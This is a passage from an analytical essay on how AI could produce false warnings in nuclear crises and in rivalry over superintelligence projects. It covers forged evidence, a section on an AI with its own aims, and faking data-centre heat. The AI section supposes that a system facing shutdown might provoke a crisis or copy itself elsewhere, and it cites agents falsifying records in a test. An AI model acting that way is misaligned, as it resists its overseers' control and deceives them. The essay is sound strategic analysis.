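If only the deceiver improves and his attempts fool the radar nine times in ten, the probability that a warning is real falls to 52 per cent. A receiver that hasn't noticed the change will still assume 91 per cent, and may launch when the warning is almost as likely to be false as real. A lead of a few months in AI could matter, and the two governments might not know which of them was ahead, because each would keep its best systems secret.

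If two rivals each had a superintelligence, and knew it, they would probably stop believing any evidence that the other could easily produce. This is roughly Crawford's result for two fully rational opponents, who ignore each other's messages. Forged videos, intercepted calls and planted documents would cause much less alarm, but such evidence would also no longer reassure anyone, so a sincere attempt to call off a crisis might fail. Each side would be left with evidence that is difficult or risky to produce, such as bombers parked in the open, and whatever its own sensors could measure. This may be the safer of the two situations for false alarms, provided that both governments have forces that can wait while they check the evidence.

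A single superintelligence creates a different danger, because its owner would gain more from hiding a real attack than from faking one. A false alarm might provoke the weaker state to fire whatever weapons it has, while screens that showed nothing as a real attack began would give it no chance to respond. An intruder also finds it easier to replay normal data, as Stuxnet did, than to invent a missile attack. But a weaker state that understood this would stop trusting quiet screens. It might not worry if its submarines were safe, but if its few missiles sat in known places, it might start to treat small anomalies, or even the absence of alarms, as a warning.

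The states most exposed in this way may also rely most on machines. Horowitz expects countries confident in their second-strike forces to be careful with AI in nuclear systems, but thinks vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. Schneider thinks North Korea would need only a small nudge about the vulnerability of its nuclear command to use its weapons first. Its 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems to be coming. Such a state would be the easiest to frighten with a forgery and among the most likely to act on it. Its more powerful rival has good reason to keep it calm. A third party might not, and to deceive North Korea it would need AI better than North Korea's, but not better than America's.

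### An AI with aims of its own

Rival governments avoid faking attacks on nuclear powers because the retaliation would fall on them. An AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend would have no cities to lose, and nobody could retaliate against it without knowing it was responsible. In that respect it resembles the third party in a catalytic war.

An AI would still need electricity, data centres, replacement chips and, for now, the people who make and run them. A large nuclear war would destroy much of that supply, and the blasts could damage electronics over a wide area. So an AI that needed to keep running to achieve its aims would have a strong reason to avoid such a war, whoever the missiles were meant for. The retaliation objection therefore still applies in another form, except to a system that no longer depended on human industry or one whose aims did not require its own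 survival.

A false alarm that stopped short of war is a more plausible goal. An AI whose operators were about to shut it down might gain from a crisis that distracted them, or that made its government unwilling to switch off a useful system. It might also have little to lose. If it had a 90 per cent chance of being shut down next week, a war certain to destroy it would take away only its 10 per cent chance of surviving. But an AI capable of causing such a crisis would presumably find less dangerous ways to delay a shutdown, such as copying itself to another computer or arguing its case.

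An AI agent could also cause a false alarm without intending to. METR concluded that the Hugging Face agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. They falsified records along the way. An agent that got into a military network for an equally trivial reason, and altered data to hide what it had done, could leave a warning system reporting something untrue. The threat of retaliation would not deter it, because it would have no plan that retaliation could spoil.

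### False evidence about AI projects

Governments may also come to need warning of one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state about to build a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They conclude that each great power should expect sabotage if it races ahead, and should therefore hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

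The threat can deter only if states can tell who is close to a superintelligence, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that they can. Nobody can yet describe a superintelligence well enough to list reliable signs that a rival is near one. The proposal also assumes that a state either has a superintelligence or doesn't, that the threshold is visible, and that an army would quickly put the system to use. She adds that if everybody believes the prize is enormous, perhaps no threat would stop a state from trying. She accepts that threats against power supplies, chips and data centres could influence a rival, but thinks governments would have more success deterring particular military uses of AI than its development.

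Physical sensors help a lot against false missiles, but less in judging whether a rival is training a superintelligence. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat, which satellites can observe. The heat shows how much computing may be going on, but not whether the computers are training a superintelligence or doing ordinary work such as recommending films. A developer could also hide a large project by dividing it among several sites, or could need fewer chips than its rivals expect because it had found a better method.

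The heat from computers is also cheap to fake. At $50 per megawatt-hour, running 100 megawatts of electric heaters in an empty building for a year would cost about $44 million, while real computers using that much power would cost billions of dollars. A government might do this to look further ahead than it was and frighten rivals into concessions. A third party that wanted two powers to fight could forge documents or plant a source to suggest that one of them was close to success. AI companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, so a rival government would have to discount many claims that look sincere, even if nobody was trying to deceive it.

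Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is close to a superintelligence. Its intelligence service has an 80 per cent chance of finding alarming evidence if this is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. After an alarming report, the probability that the rival is close rises to about 30 per cent. If forgers double the rate of false reports to 20 per cent, it rises only to about 17 per cent. Whether the government acts depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. A mistaken missile strike on a data centre might do as much harm as inaction would if the rival really were close. By the earlier formula, that gives a threshold of 50 per cent, so the government would not strike. A mistaken deniable cyberattack might do a tenth as much harm, which gives a threshold of 9 per cent. The government would launch the cyberattack even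 if it knew about the forgers, because 17 per cent is still above that threshold.

Supporters of the strategy could reply that this is how it ought to work, since the attacker doesn't need to be certain when a mistake would only delay a training run. But the victim would know that its project had been harmless, and might conclude that the attacker wanted to get ahead. If the victim's data centres also served its armed forces, it might fear that the sabotage was the start of a larger attack.

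A false alarm about an AI project would also be much harder to disprove than one about missiles, which is disproved when no warheads arrive. Inspection is the obvious remedy, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour some transparency between rivals. But Geist and Blumenthal warn that neither side could rule out that its inspectors were being shown a high-tech Potemkin village. Inspectors who could count chips and read electricity meters would be checking things that are expensive to fake. They would learn much less about the software, which a developer could copy to another site before they arrived.
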